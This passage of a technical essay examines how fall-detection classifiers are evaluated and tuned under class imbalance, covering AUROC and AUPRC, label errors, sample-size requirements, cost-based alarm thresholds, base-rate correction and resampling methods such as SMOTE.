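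Their support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.993, which sounds close to perfect. It means that an average fall scored below 0.7% of the ordinary windows, and 0.7% of 20,783 is about 145 windows. Two other classifiers reached 0.996 and still raised more false alarms at the threshold in use. The AUROC also covers very different ways of running the same detector:

| Recall | False alarms per hour | False alarms per detected fall, for someone who falls monthly |
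|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 0.06 | 40 |
| 64.3% | 0.11 | 62 |
| 81.1% | 0.56 | 250 |
| 93.7% | 2.78 | 1,070 |
| 95.1% | 5.56 | 2,100 |

Palmerini and colleagues concluded that AUROC alone cannot describe a fall detector, since a device in use has to run at one threshold.

Researchers disagree about whether precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves for rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misinterpret specificity. Many medical researchers have followed this advice. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia*, for example, used AUPRC because a large majority of uncomplicated pregnancies can produce a high AUROC despite poor sensitivity.

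Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that this confuses the classifier with the dataset it is tested on. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill and changed only the share of positives in the data. The ROC curve stayed the same, while the precision-recall curve changed a great deal. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They argue that AUROC describes the classifier alone, while AUPRC also depends on the particular dataset.

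McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. If $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case, here a fall, and $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the share of ordinary windows that score above it, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{no fall})\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

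AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of all windows that score above the threshold, so false alarms at high scores count more. In Palmerini and colleagues' data, about 1% of windows scored above the threshold that gave 81% recall, and about 5% scored above the one that gave 95%, so the false positive rate at the first threshold counts about five times as much as the rate at the second.

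Whether that weighting is desirable depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where misses do more harm, as in cancer screening, because screeners will set a low threshold, which makes mistakes among low scores matter most. They recommend AUPRC where false positives do more harm. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is simply better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited nothing in support.

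Fall detection does not fit either recommendation neatly. Misses are harmful, but a service can't set a low threshold because false alarms would overwhelm it. The usable thresholds therefore lie among the high scores, which favours AUPRC. However, a detector's AUPRC depends on the fall rate in the test data, which the testers determined when they assembled it. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that a dataset with few positives gives only an imprecise estimate of the precision-recall curve.

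AUPRC may also favour some wearers over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with five times the event rate of the other, and repeatedly kept whichever small change to the scores most improved AUPRC. The classifier got better for the group with more events and worse for the other. On four real datasets, none of them about falls, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates and grew with the difference in rates. If the result carries over to falls, choosing models by AUPRC would tend to help people who fall often at the expense of those who fall occasionally.

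As a compromise, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 10%. That limit is far too high for fall detection. A detector that flagged 10% of Palmerini and colleagues' ordinary windows would raise more than 11 false alarms an hour. Limiting it to one false alarm per 12-hour day would require a rate of about 0.07%.

Both sides accept that a high AUROC does not make a detector useful. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, neither area alone reflects the burden of false alarms at the real frequency of the disease. A plot of recall against false alarms per hour of wear is more useful for a fall detector, and Aderinola and colleagues include one in the costream study. The plot doesn't require a count of non-falls,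 and readers can apply their own fall rate to it. In that study, the classifiers differed little above about three false alarms per hour and much more below one per hour, the range that matters to a wearer.

### Swapped labels

Sensitivity and specificity swap if a researcher treats ordinary movement, rather than falls, as the "positive" class. *A Class-Imbalanced Deep Learning Fall Detection Algorithm Using Wearable Sensors* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2021) reports a sensitivity of 99.33% and a specificity of 91.86%. Most readers of the abstract would conclude that the detector misses fewer than one fall in a hundred, which is true only if falls are the positive class.

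The definitions later in the paper reverse that reading. Zhang and colleagues treat ordinary activity as the positive class and falls as the negative class, so a false positive is a missed fall. Their 99.33% is therefore the share of ordinary windows that raised no alarm. The detector caught 91.86% of the windows with falls and missed about 8%, down from 27% before they adjusted the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also combine sensitivity and specificity into an F-score, with a weight, β, set to 0.5 to give detected falls more influence. In the formula as printed, however, a smaller β gives more influence to ordinary movement. The formula also does not reproduce their results. For the model without the adjusted threshold, the printed sensitivity of 97.91% and specificity of 72.89% give an F-score of 91.6%, but they report 98.25%.

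Even the 91.86% is probably optimistic. The falls were simulated, and each one produced several one-second windows. Zhang and colleagues split the windows randomly into training and test sets, so windows from the same fall could end up in both.

AUROC would not reveal that a researcher had swapped the positive and negative classes, because its value is the same either way. A confusion matrix labelled "fall" and "no fall" would make the mistake obvious.

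### Falls that nobody reported

Labels can also be wrong because a wearer never reported a fall. If a detector catches that fall, the detection counts as a false alarm. Palmerini and colleagues add that a classifier trained on the recording learns to treat a real fall as ordinary movement.

Unreported falls can make a detector's recall look higher than it is. Suppose people fall 100 times and report 80 of the falls. A detector catches 72 of the reported falls and 10 of the 20 unreported ones. A study that counts only reported falls would calculate a recall of 72/80, or 90%, while the true figure is 82%. The study overestimates recall if people mostly fail to report mild falls, with a soft landing and a quick recovery, because those are also hard to detect.

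Checking the signal does not fully solve this. Some of the 77 FARSEEING recordings in which experts could not confirm the reported fall may contain no fall, for instance because the person gave the wrong day. But if all 77 were real falls too faint to recognise, a detector that caught 81% of the 208 verified falls and none of the 77 would have a recall of 59%. Broadley and colleagues warn that experts may verify only the falls that look the way they expect, and that developers then build detectors for those falls.

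In Broadley and colleagues' review, ten of the 18 studies that analysed recordings afterwards did not state how the researchers had identified the falls. Broadley and colleagues regard video as a possible gold standard, though cameras cover only the rooms they are installed in.

Unlabeled falls hardly affect the measured precision of a detector with thousands of false alarms, but they lower it considerably for a detector with few. If five of the 45 false alarms in the smartphone trial had been unreported falls, the detector's precision would have been 44% instead of 37.5%.

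### How many falls a claim needs

A detector that catches all ten falls in a test has a recall of 100%, but it may still miss many falls in use. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% catches $n$ independent falls in a row with probability $0.99^n$. To support the claim that the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, a test has to be long enough for this probability to drop to 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

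The test therefore needs 299 falls without a single miss. Weaker claims need fewer falls, and any miss raises the number.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Falls needed with no miss | Falls needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

At one fall per 1,000 days, recording 299 falls would take about 820 years of wear. Recruiting people who fall every month would cut that to about 25 years, which 100 people could record in three months, but the result would then apply to people who fall that often.

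Existing tests are much smaller. The studies in Broadley and colleagues' review had a median of 17.5 falls and nine participants. A detector that caught all of 18 falls would show only that its miss rate is below about 15%. Even a detector that caught all 208 verified falls in FARSEEING could still have a miss rate of 1.4%.

These numbers assume that falls are independent. A standard correction for several falls by the same person multiplies the number of falls by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of falls per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. Palmerini and colleagues had an average of 3.6 falls per person. With that average and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the 299 falls become about 530. The number rises further if falls are spread very unevenly across people. If a detector catches either all of a person's falls or none of them,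 repeated falls add no information and the test needs 299 different people.

One dataset in the review contains 142 falls, more than almost any other, but all of them come from a single resident whom a depth camera recorded for 601 days. Testing on it can show only that a detector works for that resident in that room.

Researchers can account for clustering by resampling whole people instead of single falls when they calculate a confidence interval. Aderinola and colleagues resampled people to account for clustered false alarms in the costream study. Both Aderinola and colleagues and Palmerini and colleagues kept each person's recordings out of the training data when testing on that person.

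Evidence about false alarms is easier to collect because ordinary days are plentiful. If a detector raises no false alarms in 90 days of wear, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one a month. Palmerini and colleagues' 180 hours amount to 15 days of 12 hours, so even zero false alarms in that time would only show that the rate is below about one every five days.

### The recommended measures and recent practice

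Broadley and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that tested fall detectors on real falls. They recommended reporting recall, precision and the F-measure, and using the F-measure as the standard for comparing systems, though none of the 22 studies had reported it. They advise against relying on any measure that requires a count of non-falls, which rules out accuracy, specificity and AUROC as main measures.

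They also prefer precision to the false alarm rate. A device in a drawer raises no false alarms, so the daily rate falls when people wear the device less. Precision changes little, because less wear reduces both true and false alarms. Only one of the studies clearly stated that its rate excluded time when the device was not monitoring anyone.

Palmerini and colleagues adopted the three measures but insisted on adding the false alarm rate, because it is what a wearer notices. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to the F-measure itself in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They assessed 32 measures by two criteria. The first was whether a model that gives the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. The second was whether the measure either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of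 errors. Only the F-measure failed both. They recommend AUROC, a plot of calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies), a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of clinical benefit that weighs false positives and false negatives by their consequences.

Their guidance assumes that each patient receives one prediction, so patients without the disease can be counted. A continuous stream of movement has no such group to count, and Broadley and colleagues' case against specificity still holds there. But precision and the F-measure are poor standards for comparing detectors tested on people who fall at different rates. In the review, the resident with 142 falls fell every four days on average, while another depth-camera study recorded nine falls in 3,339 days, or about one a year. A detector with 80% recall and one false alarm a day would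 have a precision of 16% for that resident and 0.2% in the other study.

Recall and false alarms per hour of wear carry over from one group to another better than precision does, and anyone who knows the wearers' fall rate can calculate precision from them. Readers can calculate all of these measures if a test report gives the number of true alarms, missed falls, false alarms, hours of wear and people.

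Recent studies follow the recommendations unevenly. In the costream study, Aderinola and colleagues used real falls and reported the F-measure and false alarm rate. In their 2026 follow-up, they scored detectors on continuous recordings of 150 real falls from 54 people. Both studies still used 20-minute excerpts from around falls, and they say pre-cut windows are the usual practice elsewhere, even among studies that use FARSEEING.

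Testing of other new systems leaves larger gaps. *TaFall* (2026) includes a long-term test of a thermal-sensing detector's false alarms in homes, and notes that a false alarm rate of 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that looks for falls and checks on the person for 60 seconds before calling for help. A researcher simulated the falls by dropping down quickly, and the team did not test whether ordinary sitting would trigger the same check.

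## How rarity pushes a classifier towards "no fall", and where to set the alarm threshold

By default, most classifiers raise an alarm when their score passes 0.5, meaning that a fall is more likely than not. If falls are rare, this rule misses many of them even when the scores are accurate, because a stretch of sensor data that looks like a fall is still probably something else. Training on data with few falls can also make the scores too low. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more falls but raises more false alarms, and if the scores are poor, the training may need to change as well.

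### Accurate probabilities can still miss falls

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fall after the classifier has processed the signal. It is easiest to read in odds, which are the probability of a fall divided by the probability of no fall. If $x$ is the signal in one window, then

$$\frac{P(\text{fall}\mid x)}{P(\text{no fall}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{fall})}{P(x\mid \text{no fall})}\times\frac{P(\text{fall})}{P(\text{no fall})}$$

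The left-hand side is the odds of a fall given the signal. The likelihood ratio on the right measures how much more often this signal occurs in falls than in ordinary movement. It is multiplied by the odds of a fall before anyone looks at the signal.

Suppose a window shows a hard impact followed by stillness, and this pattern is 100 times as likely in a fall window as in an ordinary one. The probability that this window contains a fall then depends on how many ordinary windows there are for each fall.

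| Ordinary windows per fall | Probability that this window is a fall | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | fall |
| 9 | 92% | fall |
| 145 (the data of Palmerini and colleagues) | 41% | no fall |
| 40,000 (someone who falls once a month) | 0.25% | no fall |

The last row uses the rate from Palmerini and colleagues' recordings, where about 115 windows of ordinary movement an hour passed the 1.4 g gate. Over 30 days at 12 hours a day, that gives roughly 40,000 windows for one fall.

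In the third row, 59% of the windows with this pattern are not falls, so labeling them all "fall" would add more errors than it removed. A classifier that minimizes errors must predict "no fall" until the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of ordinary windows per fall.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, give a medical example. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, to estimate the risk of cancer in premenopausal women with a tumour on or near an ovary. About 20% of the 3,369 women had cancer. The predicted risks matched the observed frequencies well, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the model detected only 31% of the cancers in the test group. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, raised that to at least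 69%. Specificity dropped from 96% to between 74% and 78%. In simulated data with 1% events, the median sensitivity at 0.5 was zero.

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, conclude that labelling everything as the common class is often the right choice if all errors are equally serious and the mix of classes is the same in use as in training. Neither condition holds for fall detection, since a missed fall usually does more harm than a false alarm, and falls are far more common in training data than in daily life.

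### Rarity does more damage when the classes overlap

Rarity would do no harm if every fall looked different from every ordinary movement. A formula from King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, a study of rare political events such as wars, shows how the two factors combine. Imagine a classifier with a single measurement, whose values form a bell curve for each class. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with means $\mu_0$ for ordinary windows and $\mu_1$ for falls. With $N$ ordinary windows per fall, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to the cut-off

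$$T = \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2} + \frac{\ln N}{\mu_1-\mu_0}$$

Rarity moves the cut-off towards the falls by $\ln N$ divided by the distance between the means, so for the same $N$ the cut-off moves further when the curves are closer together. The table gives the share of falls above the cut-off.

| Ordinary windows per fall | Recall, means 1 standard deviation apart | Recall, means 4 standard deviations apart |
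|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 98% |
| 9 | 4% | 93% |
| 145 | almost 0 | 78% |
| 40,000 | almost 0 | 26% |

*A meta-algorithm for classification using random recursive tree ensembles* (2020) uses the same two distances to illustrate that the best cut-off changes little with the class mix when the classes are well separated. This holds for the first two rows but not the last. Means four standard deviations apart give an AUROC of 0.998, slightly better than the 0.993 of Palmerini and colleagues' support vector machine, but recall still drops to 26% when falls are as rare as in daily life.

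Experiments on artificial data broadly support this. In *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020), classifiers got worse as overlap or imbalance increased, and overlap did more damage when the classes were also imbalanced. *Towards Competitive Classifiers for Unbalanced Classification Problems* (2016) cites earlier work in which the class ratio had a noticeable effect only where the classes overlapped, and overlap had the stronger effect.

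*A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) tested support vector machines and found that a larger training set can help with class imbalance but is unlikely to help when the classes overlap heavily. Where the two classes produce the same signals equally often, no classifier can do better than guess.

Much of the overlap between falls and non-falls lies in impacts of medium strength. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola and colleagues built a simple model called FallLM that turns each three-second window into a short "sentence", with one letter for the level of movement in each second and two words describing the peak. One sequence of letters counted strongly towards a fall when the peak was between 1.8 and 2.5 g, and against a fall when the peak was lower. They trace the model's many false alarms to that medium range. Moving the threshold changes how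 many windows in that range raise an alarm, but it can't separate the falls from the non-falls.

### When training distorts the scores

So far the probabilities have been correct. Training can also make them wrong, because most classifiers learn by minimising a total loss to which every window contributes. A common choice is the log loss, the negative of the log-likelihood that King and Zeng use:

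$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{falls}}\ln p_i \;-\sum_{\text{ordinary}}\ln(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that window $i$ is a fall. Suppose that adjusting one weight would lower this probability from 10% to 5% for 2,000 vigorous ordinary windows and halve it for all 143 falls. The change reduces the loss by 0.054 for each ordinary window, or 108 in total, and increases it by 0.69 for each fall, or 99 in total. Training therefore makes the change, because the total loss decreases even though the predicted probability for every fall is halved.

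A flexible model may avoid this trade-off by finding a feature that lowers the scores of the ordinary windows alone, but a simple model may be unable to. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an online textbook chapter, describes how a model can end up using almost none of its capacity for the rare class, so that even a well-placed threshold is applied to poor probabilities. It is unclear how often this happens in fall detectors.

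Class imbalance can affect decision trees more drastically. C4.5, a standard program for building them, first grows a tree of yes-or-no questions, then prunes branches that don't seem to reduce errors. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when one class is very common, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree to a single node that assigns everything to that class. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the tree gives every window the same score. The class mix has little effect on how the tree grows, so Elkan favours little or no pruning when the goal is good probability estimates.

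King and Zeng describe a different distortion, which arises in logistic regression when events are few. The mildest fall in a small sample is usually stronger than the mildest fall that can occur, while thousands of ordinary windows include movement almost as vigorous as ordinary movement can get. A cut-off drawn between the two groups is therefore too close to the falls, and the model underestimates the probability of a fall.

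For a simplified model with one input whose weight is already known, King and Zeng approximate the error in the model's constant term, the starting value before it adds the weighted inputs:

$$E(\hat\beta_0-\beta_0)\approx\frac{\bar\pi-0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

In this formula $n$ is the number of windows and $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of a fall, so $n\bar\pi$ is the expected number of falls. When falls are rare, the error is approximately $-1/(2n\bar\pi)$. This reduces the predicted odds by about 0.35% with 143 falls, 2.5% with 20 and 22% with two.

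This is tiny compared with the effect of the class mix, which divides the odds by 145 in the same data. But the simplified formula understates the problem for larger models. In King and Zeng's simulations with 20,000 observations, of which about 30 (0.15%) were events, the standard and corrected probability estimates differed by up to 1.8 percentage points on average, far more than the event rate. They expect larger effects in models with many parameters, such as neural networks.

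The size of this bias depends mainly on how few falls there are, so adding more ordinary windows can't solve it. King and Zeng advise researchers to collect every available event and usually no more than two to five times as many non-events, because further non-events add little information. In their example of 303,814 pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war, dropping nearly 300,000 peaceful pairs would change the conclusions very little. Dropping them does change the base rate in the training data, so the probabilities need correcting afterwards.

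### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose that a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$, a missed fall costs $C_{FN}$, and the probability of a fall in the current window is $p$. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, since the alarm is false with probability $1-p$. Staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

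If a missed fall and a false alarm are equally bad, the alarm threshold is 0.5. It drops to 0.33 if a missed fall is as bad as two false alarms, to 0.09 for ten and to about 0.01 for a hundred. Any threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that using a threshold of 0.1 means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive.

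In the bell-curve example, with means four standard deviations apart and 40,000 ordinary windows per fall, a threshold of 0.5 gave a recall of 26%. If a missed fall is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold is about 0.01, which raises recall to 69% and gives the wearer about nine false alarms per fall. The model and its probabilities are the same at both thresholds.

This rule can require an alarm even when a fall is unlikely. Elkan compares it with a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss would be so high if it were fraudulent.

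Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A common mistake in fall detection would be to count the whole harm of a fall as the cost of missing it. A fall can break a hip whether or not an alarm follows, so $C_{FN}$ should include only the extra harm from late help. Similarly, $C_{FP}$ should include only what an unnecessary alarm adds to an ordinary day. The cost of a miss also varies from fall to fall, just as the bank's loss depends on the size of the payment. It is close to zero if a spouse is in the room and high if the person is alone and can't get up.

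The formula requires accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't produce. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative, empirical thresholding, which tries different thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. This only requires the classifier to rank windows correctly. Resampling the training data is another way to account for costs, and in theory it can have the same effect as moving the threshold.

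### Correcting a score for the real base rate

A classifier's probabilities apply to the mix of classes it was trained on. If 10% of the training windows are falls and daily life contains one fall in 40,000 windows, the scores are far too high for daily life. Elkan proved a formula that converts them. In odds, with $b$ as the share of falls in the training data, $b'$ as the share in use, and $p$ and $p'$ as the original and corrected probabilities, it becomes

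$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

A window with a score of 0.90 has predicted odds of a fall of 9 to 1. The odds of a fall are 1 to 9 in the training data and 1 to 40,000 in daily life. The correction factor is therefore 9/40,000, or 0.000225, and the corrected odds are 9 × 0.000225, or about 0.002. In daily life, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 0.2%, or one fall in 500 such windows.

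| Score with 10% falls in training | Probability of a fall, for someone who falls monthly |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.015% |
| 0.90 | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% |
| 0.999 | 18% |
| 0.9999 | 69% |

In logistic regression, King and Zeng make the same correction in one step, by subtracting a constant from the model's intercept and leaving the input weights unchanged. Here the constant is the natural logarithm of 40,000/9, or 8.4.

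The correction does not change the order of the scores, so it can't improve AUROC or the trade-off between recall and false alarms. It does help in choosing a threshold. If a missed fall is as bad as two false alarms, the corrected probability has to exceed one third, which requires an original score of about 0.9996. A training set with only about a thousand ordinary windows is too small to show whether a score of 0.9996 is really different from 0.999.

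Elkan's proof also assumes that only the base rate changes, and that falls and ordinary movement each look as they did in training. Fall data often break this assumption, because the 20 minutes around a fall are not a random sample of a person's week, and laboratory volunteers fall differently from frail older people.

### Moving the threshold on real falls

The costream study is the most direct test of a cost-based threshold for falls. In its first version, from September 2025, Aderinola and colleagues trained a detector on 124 real falls and 1,089 windows of ordinary activity from FARSEEING, so about 10% of the examples were falls. They then ran it on 21 other recordings from nine people. Each recording was 20 minutes long and contained one fall, whose time was not given to the detector.

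Weighting a missed fall as heavily as two false alarms moved the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40. Recall rose from 0.90 to 1.00, meaning the detector caught every fall, and precision was 0.84.

With 21 falls, the improvement in recall from 0.90 to 1.00 is two more falls detected. A detector that catches 90% of falls would catch all 21 about one time in nine by luck. The exact 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 21 begins at about 84%, the recall $R$ at which $R^{21}=0.025$. Even that lower bound is generous, because the calculation assumes the falls are independent, but all 21 came from nine people.

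A precision of 0.84 with 21 true alarms means four false alarms. The recordings total seven hours, so the detector raised 0.57 false alarms per hour, about the same rate as Palmerini and colleagues' support vector machine.

In a November 2026 revision of the study, Aderinola and colleagues also tested on 21 held-out recordings from nine people, using thresholds they had chosen on 32 others at the same cost ratio of two. None of the new held-out results reached perfect recall.

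| Classifier | Falls caught at 0.50 | False alarms | Chosen threshold | Falls caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUANT | 16 of 21 | 2 | 0.36 | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| ExtraTrees | 14 of 21 | 0 | 0.29 | 16 of 21 | 4 |
| Catch22 | 14 of 21 | 3 | 0.33 | 17 of 21 | 7 |
| ResNet | 12 of 21 | 9 | 0.32 | 13 of 21 | 11 |

Every classifier in the table caught more falls but raised more false alarms at the lower threshold. The effect went in the same direction in the first version, and QUANT again had four false alarms in seven hours. Its recall of 19 out of 21 has a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 99%. MiniRocket, a fifth method, caught 17 falls, but it outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust.

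The revision also lists the thresholds that worked best on the 32 people for different cost ratios. They differ from the theoretical ones.

| Missed fall costs as much as | Threshold from the formula | QUANT | ExtraTrees | Catch22 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2 false alarms | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5 false alarms | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
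| 10 false alarms | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, three of the four classifiers did best with a threshold below 0.5. For ExtraTrees, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.34 alone raised recall from 54% to 78%. Part of the gain that people attribute to weighting misses more heavily therefore comes from choosing a threshold on real data. The best thresholds are probably low because real falls get scores that are too low, and because the detector merges neighbouring alarms, so several false windows may count as only one false alarm. ResNet's thresholds range from 0.82 to 0.03, which suggests that its scores cluster near 0 and 1 and are poor estimates of probability.

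### What a cost ratio of two means in daily life

All of these thresholds come from recordings with one fall every 20 minutes. The cost-ratio results for QUANT show how much worse the trade-off becomes at a realistic fall rate. The last column assumes one fall a month and 12 hours of wear a day.

| Change in threshold | Extra falls caught per 100 | Extra false alarms per extra fall, in the recordings | Extra false alarms per extra fall, for someone who falls monthly |
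|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.36 | 9.5 | 1.2 | about 1,250 |
| 0.36 to 0.28 | 3.2 | 4 | about 4,600 |
| 0.28 to 0.19 | 1.6 | 12 | about 13,000 |

In the recordings, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.36 is clearly worthwhile if a missed fall is twice as bad as a false alarm. In the daily life of someone who falls once a month, it is worthwhile only if a missed fall is at least 1,250 times as bad.

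Even at a threshold of 0.50, QUANT would raise about 170 false alarms for each fall it caught, so it is better than no detector only if a missed fall is worse than about 170 false alarms. Someone who considers a missed fall only as bad as two false alarms would be better off without it. Harari and colleagues tested a phone detector that raised 45 false alarms and caught 27 falls, which gives a break-even ratio of only 1.7. Participants in that trial also fell less than once a month on average, so the difference comes from the phone's much lower false alarm rate.

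Threshold tuning is still useful, but it has to use the fall rate and hours of wear expected in real use. A threshold tuned on excerpts around falls will usually be too low for the weight the researchers meant to give missed falls relative to false alarms.

### Who should set the cost ratio

Nobody can measure how many false alarms a missed fall is worth. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that thresholds should be based on clinical considerations, including the health system and the patient's values. Aderinola and colleagues also say that how serious missed falls and false alarms are depends on the setting, and they propose adapting the threshold to a person's risk and preferences.

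In a private home, the harm from a miss depends mostly on whether anyone else is there. *Falling Forward* (Aderinola, 2025) describes an older man who fell in his room at night while home alone. He couldn't get up for several hours, until he managed to crawl to his phone. A low threshold suits someone like him because a miss can mean a long lie on the floor, while a false alarm may take only a phone call or a button press to cancel. The case for a low threshold is stronger still for people with dementia, although they may be unable to cancel a false alarm.

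Care home staff will often find a resident on the floor sooner, so a miss typically does less harm than in a private home. Checking a false alarm also takes less effort, because staff only have to walk down the corridor rather than send someone across town. But false alarms add up across residents. If 40 people wore QUANT for 12 hours at a threshold of 0.50, staff would receive about 170 false alarms, or one every four minutes. At 0.36, they would receive one about every two minutes. Alarm fatigue would be likely at that rate, so a care home with this detector would probably need a higher threshold than a private home, even though its residents may fall more often. A care home with few night staff might want a different threshold for those hours.

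The cost formula gives every false alarm the same cost, so it doesn't account for the point at which people give up on the device.

Manufacturers now usually choose the threshold, although neither missed falls nor false alarms affect them directly. Wearers and their families are better placed to choose, but few people could say how many false alarms a missed fall is worth. They could more easily choose between settings described by their consequences. For QUANT, one setting would give about four false alarms a day and miss one fall in four, and another would give about twenty a day and miss one in nine. Many people would reasonably reject both and ask for a better detector.

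## Resampling and class weighting

Resampling and class weighting are common remedies for class imbalance that give falls more influence on a detector's scores during training. Lowering the alarm threshold, which changes only how the detector uses its scores, can achieve much of the same effect, and resampling and weighting usually leave the classifier's probabilities too high. They would still be worth using if they helped the classifier rank falls above ordinary movement, which changing the threshold cannot do. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from medical risk models rather than fall detectors.

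### Removing ordinary windows

Random undersampling keeps every fall and deletes ordinary windows at random until the classes reach a chosen ratio. Palmerini and colleagues had 20,783 ordinary windows, and an equal split would have kept only 143 of them. They kept 10%, which left 14 or 15 ordinary windows for each fall.

Deleting windows does little harm if the remaining ones show the same kinds of movement. King and Zeng's advice to keep only a few non-events per event was meant for estimating the coefficients of a statistical model, but a fall detector also has to avoid false alarms on rare kinds of ordinary movement. Deleting 90% of the windows at random also deletes about 90% of the heavy landings in armchairs, which are among the most useful examples for training the classifier.

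Discarding the quiet windows first is safer. Palmerini and colleagues' 1.4 g gate reduced the ratio of ordinary windows to falls from about 4,500 to 1 to 145 to 1. If the same gate runs on the device, the classifier never scores the kind of windows that were missing from its training, and its probabilities need no correction. However, the detector misses any fall too soft to pass the gate. If the gate runs only during training, the classifier has to score quiet windows unlike any it has learned from.

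### Copying and synthesising falls

Random oversampling keeps every ordinary window and adds copies of randomly chosen falls. To balance the classes in Palmerini and colleagues' data, which contain 143 falls, each fall would have to appear about 145 times. The copies contain no new information, and a flexible model may memorise the original falls.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new points between existing falls instead:

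1. Take one fall and find its nearest neighbours among the other falls, usually five, by the distance between their features.
2. Pick one of these neighbours at random.
3. Subtract the first fall's features from the neighbour's, and multiply the difference by a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
4. Add the result to the first fall's features, and label the new point a fall.

The synthetic fall is $x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i)$. Suppose a fall $x_i$ has a peak acceleration of 2.2 g and a lowest reading of 0.7 g during the descent, and its neighbour $x_j$ has a peak of 3.0 g and a low of 0.3 g. If $u$ is 0.25, the synthetic fall has a peak of 2.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 2.4 g and a low of 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6 g.

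SMOTE creates synthetic falls by interpolating between recorded ones. This can produce believable falls, but it works less well on raw signals. If two falls each have a 3 g spike but the spikes come 0.3 seconds apart, the point halfway between them has two spikes of about 2 g, which may not resemble any real fall. SMOTE also can't produce kinds of falls that lie outside the recorded ones, since it only fills the gaps between them.

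ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE, creates more synthetic points around the rare examples that have many common-class neighbours. SENN runs SMOTE and then deletes any point whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class, which reduces overlap between the classes.

### Undersampling is a threshold change in disguise

If one of eleven similar-looking windows is a fall and the other ten are ordinary movement, the probability of a fall is 1/11, or about 0.09. Randomly deleting 90% of the ordinary windows leaves, on average, one fall and one ordinary window, so a classifier trained on the reduced data gives windows like these a score of 0.5.

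The same thing happens at every score. If undersampling keeps a share $s$ of the ordinary windows, $p$ is the probability of a fall in the original data and $p_s$ is the probability in the reduced data, then

$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}=\frac{1}{s}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score above 0.5 in the reduced data therefore means that

$$p > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The cost formula for thresholds gives the same cut-off when a missed fall is as bad as ten false alarms. The table applies the same calculation to Palmerini and colleagues' data.

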